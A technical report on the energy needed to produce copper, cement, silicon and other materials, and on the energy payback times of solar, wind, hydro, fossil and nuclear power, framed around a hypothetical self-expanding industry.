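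Engineers estimate grinding energy with a formula that the American engineer Fred Bond published in 1952:

W = 10 × Wᵢ × (1 ÷ √P − 1 ÷ √F)

W is the energy in kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock. F and P are the sizes of the rock before and after grinding, in thousandths of a millimetre, and Wᵢ is a measure of the rock's hardness, about 14 for a typical copper ore. Grinding lumps of 10 centimetres to grains of 0.15 millimetres takes 11 kilowatt-hours per tonne. For the 200 tonnes of rock that yield one tonne of copper, that is 2.2 MWh, or 8 GJ. Crushing, flotation and pumping raise the plant's electricity use to around 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, or 14 GJ per tonne of copper.

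Diesel for trucks adds about 10 GJ. Smelting and refining take about 8 GJ more, including some 0.35 MWh of electricity for electrorefining, which dissolves impure copper and deposits it again as pure metal. The total is around 32 GJ per tonne of copper, three-quarters of it for mining, grinding and separating the rock. This is a rough estimate, because mines differ greatly in rock hardness, depth and the amount of waste they move.

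The thermodynamic minimum for concentrating copper would be only about 0.25 GJ per tonne of copper, even if single copper atoms were scattered evenly through the rock. Grinding needs much more because almost all of its energy turns into heat as rocks and steel balls knock against each other. Very little goes into making new surfaces, and most of those surfaces are in worthless rock.

The energy needed to mine and grind ore for each tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the ore grade, the share of copper in the rock. The table assumes the same rock and recovery rate throughout, with 0.12 GJ per tonne of ore for mining and grinding and 8 GJ per tonne of copper for smelting and refining.

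| Copper in the ore | Rock per tonne of copper | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | about 100 t | 20 GJ |
| 0.6% | about 200 t | 32 GJ |
| 0.3% | about 400 t | 57 GJ |
| 0.15% | about 800 t | 105 GJ |

Poorer ores often also have smaller mineral grains, so they need finer grinding. By Bond's formula, grinding to 0.075 millimetres instead of 0.15 takes about 43 per cent more energy. Miners have generally worked the richer deposits first, so an industry that expanded its copper supply many times over would probably have to use the poorer ores further down this table. The problem is much smaller for aluminium and iron, because their ores contain tens of per cent of metal.

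Much of copper production already runs on electricity, including grinding, flotation and electrorefining. Mines commonly use electric shovels. Diesel haul trucks are the main exception. Smaller battery trucks and overhead power lines for trucks are in commercial use, but most of the largest trucks still burn diesel. An electric truck needs less than half as much energy as a diesel one for the same work, so a fully electric mine and smelter might use about 26 GJ per tonne of copper.

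Producers also extract copper commercially from oxide ores. Sulphuric acid trickles through heaps of crushed rock and dissolves the copper, and an electric current then deposits the metal from the solution. The deposition step takes about 2 MWh per tonne of copper, but this route avoids fine grinding, flotation and smelting. The route suits only some ores and needs sulphuric acid, much of which now comes from smelters that process sulphide ore.

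### Cement

Cement takes less energy per tonne than any of the metals made from ore, but construction uses so much of it that the total is large. The plant grinds limestone and clay together and heats them in stages. At around 900 °C the limestone breaks down:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

The calcium oxide, or lime, then reacts with the minerals in the clay at about 1,450 °C in a rotating kiln to form hard lumps called clinker. The plant cools the clinker and grinds it to powder with gypsum and other minerals.

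In cement making, breaking down the limestone uses the most energy. The reactions that make a tonne of clinker absorb about 1.75 GJ of heat, after subtracting the heat released when the lime combines with the clay. The minimum set by the Gibbs free energy is lower, about 1.1 GJ. The best kilns use about 3.0 GJ per tonne of clinker, and the world average is about 3.5 GJ. Most of the heat beyond the 1.75 GJ is lost in the exhaust gas and through the kiln's shell, or is used to dry damp raw materials.

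Finished cement contains on average a little over 70 per cent clinker, so it takes about 2.5 GJ of kiln heat per tonne. Grinding and other machinery add about 0.1 MWh of electricity, for a total of 2.9 GJ. The fuel supplies heat but has no chemical role. Common substitutes for clinker are slag from blast furnaces and ash from coal power plants. An industry without coal would have neither and would need to use ground limestone, heated clay or more clinker. Cement made almost entirely of clinker takes about 3.7 GJ per tonne.

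Limestone would still release carbon dioxide if it were heated electrically, about half a tonne for each tonne of clinker. This adds to the plant's energy needs only if the industry captures the gas. The gas could be a concentrated source of carbon for anodes or for making silicon, if the industry had enough electricity to turn it back into carbon.

No electric kiln makes cement on a commercial scale. Pilot projects heat the raw materials with plasma torches or with electric elements around the vessel where the limestone breaks down. Others try to avoid the kiln by extracting lime from rock with a low-temperature electrochemical process. A good electric kiln could lose less heat than a fuel-burning one because it produces no combustion exhaust, but it is too early to count on a large energy saving.

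### Silicon

Silicon is made from quartz, a form of silicon oxide and one of the most common minerals on Earth. Splitting the oxide takes at least 30 GJ per tonne of silicon, or 8.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, almost the same as aluminium oxide takes per tonne of aluminium. But solar cells need extremely pure silicon, and nearly all current panels use silicon cut from a single crystal. Meeting these requirements takes several times as much energy as extracting the silicon from quartz.

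To make silicon, an arc furnace first heats quartz with coal, charcoal or wood chips to about 2,000 °C. The carbon removes the oxygen, leaving metallurgical silicon that is 98 to 99 per cent pure. Each kilogram of silicon takes about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity and about a kilogram of carbon, which would release about 9 kilowatt-hours if burned. Some commercial producers already avoid fossil carbon by using charcoal and hydroelectric power.

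The plant then purifies the silicon by converting it into a compound it can distil, because impurities are much easier to remove from a liquid or gas than from a solid. In the usual method, the Siemens process, the plant reacts silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32 °C. It distils this liquid and passes the vapour over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to 1,050–1,150 °C. Pure silicon, called polysilicon, builds up on the rods over several days, while the rods radiate heat to the reactor's cooled walls. Modern plants use about 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in total, making purification the most energy-intensive step.

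The main alternative is the fluidised bed, which IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) describes. A stream of gas suspends small silicon grains in a reactor at 600–700 °C, where silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, breaks down and deposits silicon on them. The reactor is cooler, has no heated rods and runs continuously, so it needs less energy. Reported figures are commonly about 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. The process is commercial, but its market share was only about 10 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in the latest industry survey, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). The survey's forecast is about 28 per cent within a decade. GCL Technology, a Chinese company, has been the only large producer since REC Silicon closed its American fluidised-bed operations in early 2025.

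To grow a crystal, the next plant melts the polysilicon in a crucible, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it upwards. The liquid freezes onto the seed in the same atomic pattern and forms a long cylinder. Heating and melting silicon takes about 0.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, but keeping the furnace hot while the crystal grows raises the total to about 25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The standard method now is to refill the crucible between crystals, which saves time and energy.

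Finally, saws trim the cylinder into a square block and slice it into wafers with wire covered in diamond grit. The wire turns part of the silicon into dust, known as kerf loss. IEA PVPS puts the width of each cut, the kerf, at about 50 micrometres in 2024, so a kilogram of wafers 130 micrometres thick takes almost 1.4 kilograms of crystal. Factories recycle little of the dust because the sawing contaminates it, but they can return the pieces trimmed off the cylinder to the crucible after little more than crushing and cleaning. Both losses are shrinking. Matthias Stucki, who contributed to the inventories, said in pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) that factories now reuse more of their trimmings and cut with thinner wires.

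The table adds up the energy needed to make one kilogram of finished wafers, assuming this takes 1.4 kilograms of crystal and 1.54 kilograms of metallurgical silicon.

| Stage | kWh per kg of that stage's product | kWh per kg of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz to metallurgical silicon, electricity | 12 | 18 |
| Quartz to metallurgical silicon, carbon | 9 | 14 |
| Purification, Siemens process | 55 | 77 |
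| Crystal growth | 25 | 35 |
| Sawing | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **about 152** |

The total is equivalent to about 550 GJ per tonne, 18 times the thermodynamic minimum. A fluidised bed using 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would lower it to about 370 GJ. The solar industry can use such an energy-intensive material because each square metre of panel needs only a few hundred grams. The energy needed to make a finished panel also depends on its glass, frame and cell processing.

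The 2026 inventories draw on 83 factories, all but one of them in China, that applied to supply French solar projects. They cover about 29 per cent of the world's polysilicon capacity. France favours panels with a low carbon footprint in its tenders for these projects, so IEA PVPS warns that the sample may be cleaner than the industry as a whole. A self-expanding industry would presumably copy the better plants, so this bias matters less here than it would in an estimate of present emissions.

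### Why some materials have more room to improve

The best blast furnaces use little more than twice the thermodynamic minimum energy for iron, and aluminium smelting, including refining and anode production, uses about three times its minimum. Breaking strong chemical bonds accounts for a large part of the energy used in both cases. Because energy is a major expense for products that sell at a low price per tonne, decades of competition have already removed much of the waste. Cement is in a similar position when the heat kilns use is compared with the heat the reactions absorb.

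Most of the energy used to make copper goes into processing rock that the plant discards, while for silicon most of it goes into keeping furnaces hot for days as crystals form. The minimum energy for removing impurities and ordering a crystal is close to zero, so it is physically possible to cut energy use more than tenfold.

It is less certain whether anyone can achieve them. Titanium production has used far more energy than its minimum since the 1940s, despite many attempts to replace the standard process. Further savings also tend to need more heat exchangers, insulation or time in the furnace, and a rapidly growing industry has to count the energy needed to make that equipment too. For silicon, pv magazine reports that the International Renewable Energy Agency expects electricity use to fall by only 6 per cent between 2025 and 2030, both for polysilicon and for crystals and wafers. Using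 less silicon looks easier than making it more efficiently, since polysilicon use per wafer is forecast to fall by about 26 per cent in ten years in the survey that PV Tech describes.

### The five materials compared

The table gives rounded values in GJ per tonne, covering every step from mining to the finished material. The electric route uses no fossil fuel. Its figures are estimates, and those for processes still at the pilot stage could easily be wrong by 25%.

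| Material | Minimum | Best practice | Typical now | Electric route | Status of electric route in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 6.6 | 17 | 25 | 16 | Hydrogen: pilots and plants in development. Electrolysis: pilots |
| Steel from scrap | near 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Commercial, with some gas and coal |
| Primary aluminium | 29 | 75 | 84 | 80 | Smelting commercial. Inert anodes and electric refining: pilots |
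| Copper | below 0 | 20 (rich ore) | 32 | 26 | Mostly commercial, except the largest trucks |
| Cement | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3 | Pilots |
| Silicon wafers | 30 | 370 | 550 | 370 | Commercial, with charcoal as the source of carbon |

An industry without fossil fuel would therefore have to scale up several processes that no one yet runs at full size, mainly for steel and cement. All of them have worked in pilots, and none needs a scientific breakthrough. Cheap coal and gas are a major reason they have spread slowly, but this would not hold back an industry that had access to neither fuel.

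Suppose a plain factory hall of 1,000 square metres holds 100 tonnes of machinery. The hall's frame, walls and reinforcing bars contain 60 tonnes of steel, and its floor and foundations contain 300 cubic metres of concrete made with 90 tonnes of cement. The machinery and wiring contain another 90 tonnes of steel, 5 tonnes of copper, 5 tonnes of aluminium and 10 kilograms of silicon in motor drives and controls.

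| Material | Amount | Energy now | Energy by electric route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 150 t | 3,750 GJ | 2,400 GJ |
| Cement | 90 t | 260 GJ | 270 GJ |
| Aluminium | 5 t | 420 GJ | 400 GJ |
| Copper | 5 t | 160 GJ | 130 GJ |
| Silicon | 0.01 t | 6 GJ | 4 GJ |
| **Total** | | **about 4,600 GJ** | **about 3,200 GJ** |

The electric total is about 890 MWh. Solar panels in Central Europe rated at about 740 kilowatts in total would generate that much in a year. The sum leaves out sand and gravel, transport, machining, assembly, and chip manufacture, which takes far more energy than producing the silicon in the chips. Steel accounts for three-quarters of the total, so the source of the steel matters more than any other choice. If the builders could use scrap at 6 GJ per tonne, the present-day figure would drop from 4,600 to about 1,750 GJ.

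## Energy payback of solar panels, wind turbines and fuel-burning plants

A large solar plant or wind farm built today has an energy payback time of about seven to sixteen months, depending mostly on the site. For gas plants, it is about two months, but only if wells and pipelines keep supplying them with gas.

The totals below add electricity and the heat content of fuel, as the sums for materials did. Figures without a named source are rounded engineering values, or are calculated from such values and the energy requirements of materials given above.

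### Where the solar data come from

The most detailed public data on solar manufacturing are the 2026 inventories from IEA PVPS, a research programme under the International Energy Agency. They exist because France has, since 2013, judged bids for larger solar projects partly by the carbon footprint of their panels. For each component, a manufacturer can accept a default value or submit an assessment of its own factory. A panel with a mostly Chinese supply chain would probably exceed the limit of 550 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt if its manufacturer used default values throughout, so manufacturers have a strong reason to submit real data.

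Consultants record what a factory uses and produces over 12 months. The certification company Certisolis checks the evidence, the French environment agency ADEME approves it, and inspectors visit some of the sites. For the inventories, researchers took 89 assessments from 2022 to 2025, dropped six that were inconsistent or unrepresentative, and averaged the rest, giving larger factories more weight. Of the 83 factories, 23 make finished panels and 60 make components. All but one are in China, as is most of the industry. In 2024, China made 93 per cent of the world's polysilicon and 86 per cent of its silicon panels.

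The data are thinner for the later stages of production. The sample covers 16 per cent of the world's wafer capacity, 7 per cent of its cell capacity and 9 per cent of its panel capacity. Where a factory had not reported an input, the researchers entered zero or an average from the other factories. Some figures come from other sources. For TOPCon cells, now the most common type, *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists 16.6 to 19.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square metre of cell, taken from a 2019 study of manufacturing costs. Data for mountings and cables are often older, and those for rooftop systems date from 2006.

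### A silicon solar plant, part by part

A current TOPCon panel with glass on both sides produces 232 watts per square metre in full sun, so a kilowatt takes 4.3 square metres of panel. According to IEA PVPS, that much panel weighs about 54 kilograms, including 42 kilograms of glass, 5.4 of plastics, 4.6 of aluminium frame and 1.3 of silicon.

Making those 1.3 kilograms of wafers takes about 1.9 kilograms of new polysilicon. In the inventories, purifying a kilogram by the Siemens process takes 53 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 6 of heat, while a fluidised bed takes 11 of electricity and 7 of heat. Growing and shaping the crystals takes about 24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of finished block, and sawing takes 2.3 kilowatt-hours per square metre of wafer. The whole chain takes about 157 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of wafers, close to the earlier estimate of 152 from typical values for each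 step.

The table gives the energy for one kilowatt of a large ground-mounted plant, in kilowatt-hours. The silicon and cell rows use the electricity figures from the inventories, and the other panel rows use their material weights. The rows below the panel total are mostly engineering estimates.

| Part | Electricity | Fuel and feedstock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz to metallurgical silicon | 25 | 25 | 50 |
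| Purification | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Crystals and wafers | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Cells, including chemicals, gases and silver | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Glass | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Aluminium frame | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Plastics | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Copper, junction box and assembly | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Finished panel** | **390** | **320** | **710** |
| Rejected and replaced panels (3%) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mounting (40 kg of steel) | 40 | 290 | 330 |
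| Inverter, transformer and cables | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Transport and installation | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Whole plant** | **515** | **775** | **1,290** |

Making the silicon, from quartz to finished wafers, takes only 16 per cent of the total energy, less than the steel that holds the panels up. Producing all polysilicon in fluidised beds would cut the total by only about 5 per cent, so further savings now depend mainly on the steel, glass, aluminium and plastic.

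A rough check using carbon emissions supports the panel figure. Stucki attributes 12.4 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to the panels of a rooftop system in Central Europe, or about 330 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity over 30 years. The 390 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 320 kilowatt-hours of fuel in the table would also emit about 330 kilograms, assuming 0.65 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for Chinese electricity and 0.25 for fuel.

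The estimate for the rest of the plant is less certain. Mountings can weigh from about 25 to 70 kilograms per kilowatt, depending on wind, snow and soil, which can change the total by up to a fifth. Adding up only the main materials also leaves out many small items. The table's total is about 2.2 megawatt-hours of primary energy per kilowatt, compared with 3.5 to 4.0 in the fuller inventories that Beck set aside. Panels have become more efficient, which probably explains part of the difference. If the fuller inventories still applied, payback times would be about 70 per cent longer than those below.

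IEA PVPS gives average yields for large plants in 29 countries. In South Africa, one of the sunniest, a kilowatt of panels produces 1,808 kilowatt-hours a year, and in Germany it produces 978. Dividing 1,290 kilowatt-hours by these yields gives a payback time of 0.7 years in South Africa and 1.3 years in Germany. At the world average yield of 1,335 kilowatt-hours, the payback time is just under a year.

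This seems to match the estimate of about one year, depending on location, in *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, but partly by coincidence, because that estimate appears to count output as primary energy. The previous edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025), which gives 1.1 years for northern Europe and 0.9 for the south, notes that the result depends on the efficiency of the grid. If output is counted as primary energy, the plant in the table would repay its energy in 0.8 years in Germany and 0.4 in South Africa. Fraunhofer ISE's figure is probably higher because it reflects older or more complete data on manufacturing.

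An industry without fossil fuel would have to replace the 775 kilowatt-hours of fuel and feedstock. Hydrogen steelmaking would save about 100 kilowatt-hours on the mounting, but making the plastics from carbon dioxide or plants would probably add about as much. The total would stay near 1,300 kilowatt-hours, nearly all of it electricity.

Building the factories adds little to the energy needed to make solar panels. The inventories assign about 0.13 kilograms of machinery to each kilowatt of panels for the silicon and crystal-growing stages. That figure spreads each machine over its working life, but a growing industry has to build its machines first. If the machines last ten years and the industry doubles every year, the amount rises to about 0.9 kilograms per kilowatt. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, this is still only 25 kilowatt-hours, or 2 per cent of the total. The time needed to build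 factories would probably slow a solar industry more than the energy needed to build them.

The inventories also include a simulated factory, which Fraunhofer ISE designed from equipment now on sale. It makes everything from crystals to finished panels on one site, as a self-expanding industry might. Keeping the steps together reduces breakage and removes the need for packaging between them. Factories in cold climates can use up to 9 per cent less electricity than those in warm ones because they need less cooling.

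### What shortened the payback time

Solar cells used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE, which attributes the drop to higher efficiency, thinner wafers, diamond wire saws and larger crystals. At 16 grams per watt, purifying the silicon would take about 870 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels even in today's plants, which is more than it now takes to make the entire panel.

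The eightfold reduction has three roughly separable causes. A typical wafer in 2004 was about 300 micrometres thick, and sawing turned another 200 micrometres of silicon into dust. The assumed figures in the 2026 inventories are 130 and 50 micrometres, so the silicon needed for each square metre of wafer fell by a factor of 2.8. Panel efficiency rose from about 13.5 to 23.2 per cent, which reduced the area needed per watt by a factor of 1.7.

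The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from wasting less silicon between the purification plant and the saw. Cutting a round crystal into a square block removes almost half of it. Factories now remelt most of these trimmings, which supply 48 per cent of the silicon in the crucible. According to IEA PVPS, a change in cell design made this easier. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, and the phosphorus or antimony in newer wafers makes the electrical properties of recycled silicon easier to control than the boron and gallium in older ones did.

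Higher efficiency has a wider effect than thinner wafers because it reduces everything that depends on panel area, including glass, frames and mountings. If panel efficiency rose from 23 to 30 per cent with the same weight and manufacturing energy per square metre, each kilowatt would need 23 per cent less material and energy. Philipps and Warmuth report that the efficiency of commercial silicon panels has risen from about 17 to just under 25 per cent in ten years. They expect laboratory cells that combine silicon with a second material, perovskite, to reach up to 35 per cent. Silicon now accounts for a sixth of the total energy input, so halving its use with thinner wafers would shorten the payback time by only about 8 per cent.

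### Wind turbines

A wind turbine is mostly steel. The table compares a 4.2-megawatt turbine on land with a 15-megawatt turbine at sea, in kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of rated power. The turbine on land contains about 530 tonnes of steel and iron, including the reinforcing bars in its foundation. The turbine at sea contains about 3,300 tonnes, nearly half of it in the tube driven into the seabed.

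| Part | Onshore | Offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 1,050 | 1,830 |
| Concrete | 40 | – |
| Blades | 400 | 390 |
| Magnets | 15 | 65 |
| Copper, aluminium, cables and substations | 115 | 280 |
| Electronics, oil and other parts | 65 | 95 |
| Transport and installation | 130 | 230 |
| **Total** | **about 1,800** | **about 2,900** |

The onshore foundation weighs more than the rest of the turbine, but its concrete accounts for only 2 per cent of the energy input, because concrete is mostly sand and gravel. Blades are glass fibre set in resin, with some carbon fibre in the longest ones. They take around 100 gigajoules per tonne to make, more than primary aluminium, and much of that is the energy content of oil that becomes part of the resin.

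Many turbines contain permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. An offshore turbine whose rotor drives the generator directly needs about ten tonnes of them. A gearbox lets the generator spin faster, so it can be smaller and use far fewer magnets, and some designs use none. Making the magnets takes perhaps 350 gigajoules per tonne, but a turbine uses too few of them to affect the payback time much. For an automated industry, the difficulty would be obtaining and separating the neodymium.

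A turbine on a good onshore site has a capacity factor of about 35 per cent, produces 3,070 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt and repays its energy in about seven months. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, payback takes ten months. The offshore turbine has a capacity factor of about 50 per cent and repays its energy in about eight months, because stronger and steadier wind at sea roughly compensates for the heavier structure. Maintenance ships burn fuel equal to about half a per cent of the offshore turbine's output, counting a unit of fuel energy as equal to a unit of electricity.

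Solar and wind power need similar amounts of steel for the same average output, which helps explain why their payback times are so close. Per kilowatt of average output, the onshore turbine needs about 360 kilograms of steel and iron, the offshore turbine about 440, and solar mountings about 190 in South Africa and 360 in Germany. Cleaner steelmaking therefore helps wind the most. Making steel with hydrogen instead of in a blast furnace would cut the energy needed to make the onshore turbine by about 17 per cent, though resin made without oil would cancel part of the saving.

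### Hydropower

The energy needed to build a hydroelectric plant depends mainly on the shape of the valley. A dam in a narrow gorge with a high drop needs much less concrete per kilowatt than one across a wide, shallow river. A one-gigawatt plant might need 2 million cubic metres of concrete, 80,000 tonnes of steel, 20,000 tonnes of turbines, generators and gates, and 10 million cubic metres of excavation. Producing the materials and equipment and doing the excavation would take about 1.7 terawatt-hours. At a capacity factor of 50 per cent, the plant would produce 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, giving an energy payback time of under five months. Payback can take only weeks at a good site and more than a year at a poor one.

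Hydropower also performs well over its full lifetime because dams last much longer than panels or turbines. Stucki estimates hydropower's emissions at 4.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 14.1 for wind and 19.7 for rooftop solar.

Hydropower's weakness as a basis for growth is that large dams commonly take five to ten years to build. If an average of four years passes between spending the energy and receiving the first output, the growth formula gives a doubling time of 1.6 years, compared with about three months if payback time were the only limit. Suitable rivers would also run out.

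### Why gas and coal need a different sum

A solar panel needs no mine or pipeline to supply its sunlight, whereas a gas or coal plant depends on a system that must find, extract and deliver fuel for as long as the plant runs. The plant's energy payback time seems very short if the calculation leaves out that system.

A modern gas plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well, and turns about 55 per cent of the fuel's heat into electricity. Building it takes about 550 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilowatt of capacity, less than half as much as a solar plant. Because it can run almost all the time, it produces about 7,450 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, and generates as much energy as its construction used in less than four weeks.

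The fuel supply takes energy both to build and to run. Drilling and fracturing a productive shale gas well takes roughly 11 gigawatt-hours, mostly as diesel and steel pipe. In its first year the well can supply a plant of about 53 megawatts, so the well adds about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of plant capacity. Pipelines and gas processing add about 250. The complete system therefore takes about 1,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt to build.

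Once a gas-fired power plant is running, compressors and processing plants consume about a tenth of its gas supply. Production from a shale well commonly falls by more than half in the first year, so new wells must be drilled to keep output level. Processing, compression and continued drilling together use energy equal to about 20 per cent of the power plant's electricity.

If upkeep takes a share u of a system's output, only the rest can go into growth. The limit becomes:

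g = (1 − u) ÷ T

Here T is the payback time for building the plant and its fuel supply, ignoring upkeep. For the gas system, T is 0.13 years and u is 0.2, so g is about 6 per year, or 600 per cent a year. Dividing T by 1 − u gives an effective payback time of 0.17 years, or about two months, which is several times shorter than for solar or wind power. The calculation doesn't count the energy in the gas as an investment, just as the solar calculation doesn't count sunlight.

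Coal takes more effort to move. A one-gigawatt coal plant running at 80 per cent of full output burns about 3 million tonnes a year (around 8,200 tonnes a day). In the coal example given earlier, supplying the fuel takes 2.3 megajoules per kilogram and yields about 8.4 megajoules of electricity, so upkeep equals 27 per cent of the output. The plant's own share of 0.11 megajoules per kilogram gives a payback time of about five months over a 30-year life. Adding up the energy used to make its main materials gives only about seven weeks, so even this simple part of the estimate can vary widely. Opening a mine and building the trains might take another seven weeks' worth of output. With upkeep included, the effective payback time is between 0.4 and 0.7 years.

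Coal power has a low EROI, but if energy were the only constraint it could grow about as fast as solar or wind power, because most of its energy investment comes after construction. However, a coal plant needs fuel for as long as it runs. If a mine or railway stopped, the plant would shut down when its stockpile ran out, usually within weeks. A gas plant with no local storage would stop within hours or days of losing its supply. Solar panels would keep producing for years, with output falling gradually as inverters and other parts failed.

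### Why published values differ

Analysts' payback times for the same solar plant can differ by a factor of about three. The table gives payback times for the plant described above under four common methods, with a grid efficiency of 0.35 for those that use primary energy.

| What the analyst divides | Germany | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the panel alone ÷ delivered electricity | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
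| Energy in the whole plant ÷ delivered electricity | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Primary energy in the whole plant ÷ output as primary energy | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| Primary energy in the whole plant ÷ delivered electricity | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

The first two rows differ because they use different boundaries. Leaving out mountings, cables and inverters nearly halves the payback time, while including batteries would lengthen it. The last two rows differ only in how they count the output. The last row mixes the two conventions, which gives the longest payback time.

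Location can matter as much as the convention. Panels on a German façade produce about a third less than panels in a large German plant, according to IEA PVPS, because vertical panels catch less sun. An average for solar power in Germany therefore depends on where the panels are.

Lifetime hardly affects payback time, but EROI rises in proportion to lifetime. Fraunhofer ISE assumes a 20-year lifetime and concludes that a system in Sicily can produce twenty times the energy invested in it. With the 30-year panel life that Stucki uses, the same system would produce almost thirty times the energy invested, less the energy for replacement inverters and a small loss from ageing.

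Solar estimates also differ widely because some use old data. In the IEA PVPS example with 18 per cent efficient panels, each kilowatt of capacity required about 4.8 megawatt-hours of primary energy, more than twice the present figure. Wind estimates vary less with the age of the data because towers are still mostly steel, but the choice of site can easily change them by a factor of two. Some analysts count a fossil plant's fuel as part of the energy invested. The plant then never reaches payback, because its fuel always contains more energy than the electricity it delivers.

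### The generators compared

The growth ceiling in the table is the rate at which a fleet would grow if it reinvested all its output with no lag. The last doubling time includes a lag based roughly on current construction times: half a year for solar, one year for onshore wind, one and a half for offshore wind, two for gas, three for coal and four for hydropower. None of the figures includes storage or backup, which would affect solar and wind most.

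| Generator | Payback time (years) | Growth ceiling per year | Doubling time, no lag (years) | Doubling time with lag (years) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, South Africa | 0.7 | 140% | 0.5 | 0.8 | Mounting steel and small items missing from the sum |
| Solar, Germany | 1.3 | 75% | 0.9 | 1.2 | The same |
| Onshore wind | 0.6 | 170% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Wind speed at the site |
| Offshore wind | 0.7 | 150% | 0.5 | 1.1 | Water depth and weight of the foundation |
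| Hydropower | 0.4 | 260% | 0.3 | 1.6 | Shape of the valley |
| Gas, with fuel supply | 0.2 | 600% | 0.1 | 0.7 | Output of the wells and how fast it falls |
| Coal, with fuel supply | 0.4–0.7 | 140–260% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.3–1.7 | Energy used for mining and transport |

Lag reduces the ratio between the slowest and fastest doubling times from about eight to little more than two, and solar power at a sunny site then doubles almost as fast as gas. Faster construction would help gas, coal and hydropower most, but they also have the largest and most complicated structures to build. Solar plants consist of many identical small parts, and each section can start producing as soon as workers or robots connect it.

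## Nuclear fission as a power source for growing industry

A nuclear reactor can run day and night for a year or more on one load of fuel, so an industry powered by reactors would need much less energy storage than one powered by the sun. Reactors get their heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, and most use the heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine. A one-gigawatt reactor uses about 24 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, according to *Energy Return on Investment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. A coal plant of the same size burns about 3 million tonnes of coal a year. An automated base could therefore keep several years' nuclear fuel in a single building.

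Reactors also need little land and metal. A solar plant in South Africa would need about 18 square kilometres of panels, spread over perhaps 50 square kilometres of land, to match the yearly output of a one-gigawatt reactor. A nuclear station occupies one or two square kilometres, not counting the uranium mine. Recent large reactor designs contain 33 to 46 kilograms of metal per kilowatt of capacity, or about 40 to 55 kilograms per kilowatt of average output, compared with 190 to 360 kilograms per kilowatt of average output for solar mountings alone.

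Reactors supply steady power, but most have to shut down for refuelling. This is partly why their average capacity factor worldwide was 83.7 per cent in 2025 (World Nuclear Association, *Global highlights for 2025*, 2026). *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (Li, She and Zhang, 2026) models a reactor beside a data centre in Texas and assumes a 29-day outage each year. A base with one reactor would need another source of power during each outage, while a base with many could stagger the outages.

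Reactors turn about a third of their heat into electricity, and factories could use some of the rest. Ordinary reactors make steam at a little under 300 °C, which is hot enough to dissolve alumina but far too cool to calcine it or make cement.

### The energy account

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that ordinary reactors split. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A mill crushes the ore, dissolves the uranium and recovers it as a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns this into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235 to between 2 and 5 per cent. Finally, a fuel factory makes the enriched uranium into oxide pellets and seals them in zirconium alloy tubes.

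The table gives the energy needed for a one-gigawatt reactor, in gigawatt-hours. It uses World Nuclear Association data, with the fuel figures scaled to an 80-tonne first core enriched to 2.3 per cent. A few entries count electricity as primary energy, which makes them slightly too high.

| Item | Before start-up | Each year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | 840 | – |
| Mining and milling uranium | 32 | 17 |
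| Conversion | 22 | 12 |
| Enrichment by centrifuge | 10 | 6 |
| Fuel fabrication | 23 | 7 |
| Running and maintaining the plant | – | 24 |
| Storing and transporting waste | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **about 930** | **about 76** |

The reactor produces 7,500 gigawatt-hours a year, so it takes just over six weeks to generate as much energy as was initially invested in it. After that, fuel and upkeep take only about 1 per cent of its output. Dismantling the plant decades later takes roughly another 250 gigawatt-hours.

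Fuel is a small part of the initial investment even on less favourable data. *Nuclear Energy Return on Energy Investment* (Smith, Blink and colleagues, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2013) gives higher values for nearly every stage of fuel production. These values would raise the energy needed for the first core from 87 to about 270 gigawatt-hours, and the payback time to just under eight weeks.

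The construction figure matters far more and is less certain. It comes from a 2013 comparison of power plants led by Weissbach. The World Nuclear Association gets a similar result for one large European design by multiplying the reactor's 44 tonnes of metal per megawatt by 60 gigajoules per tonne and adding the energy for the concrete. At 25 gigajoules per tonne, the value used above for ordinary steel, the materials would take less than half as much energy. But a reactor also needs special alloys, precise machining and long testing, and the energy for these is easy to leave out when adding up materials.

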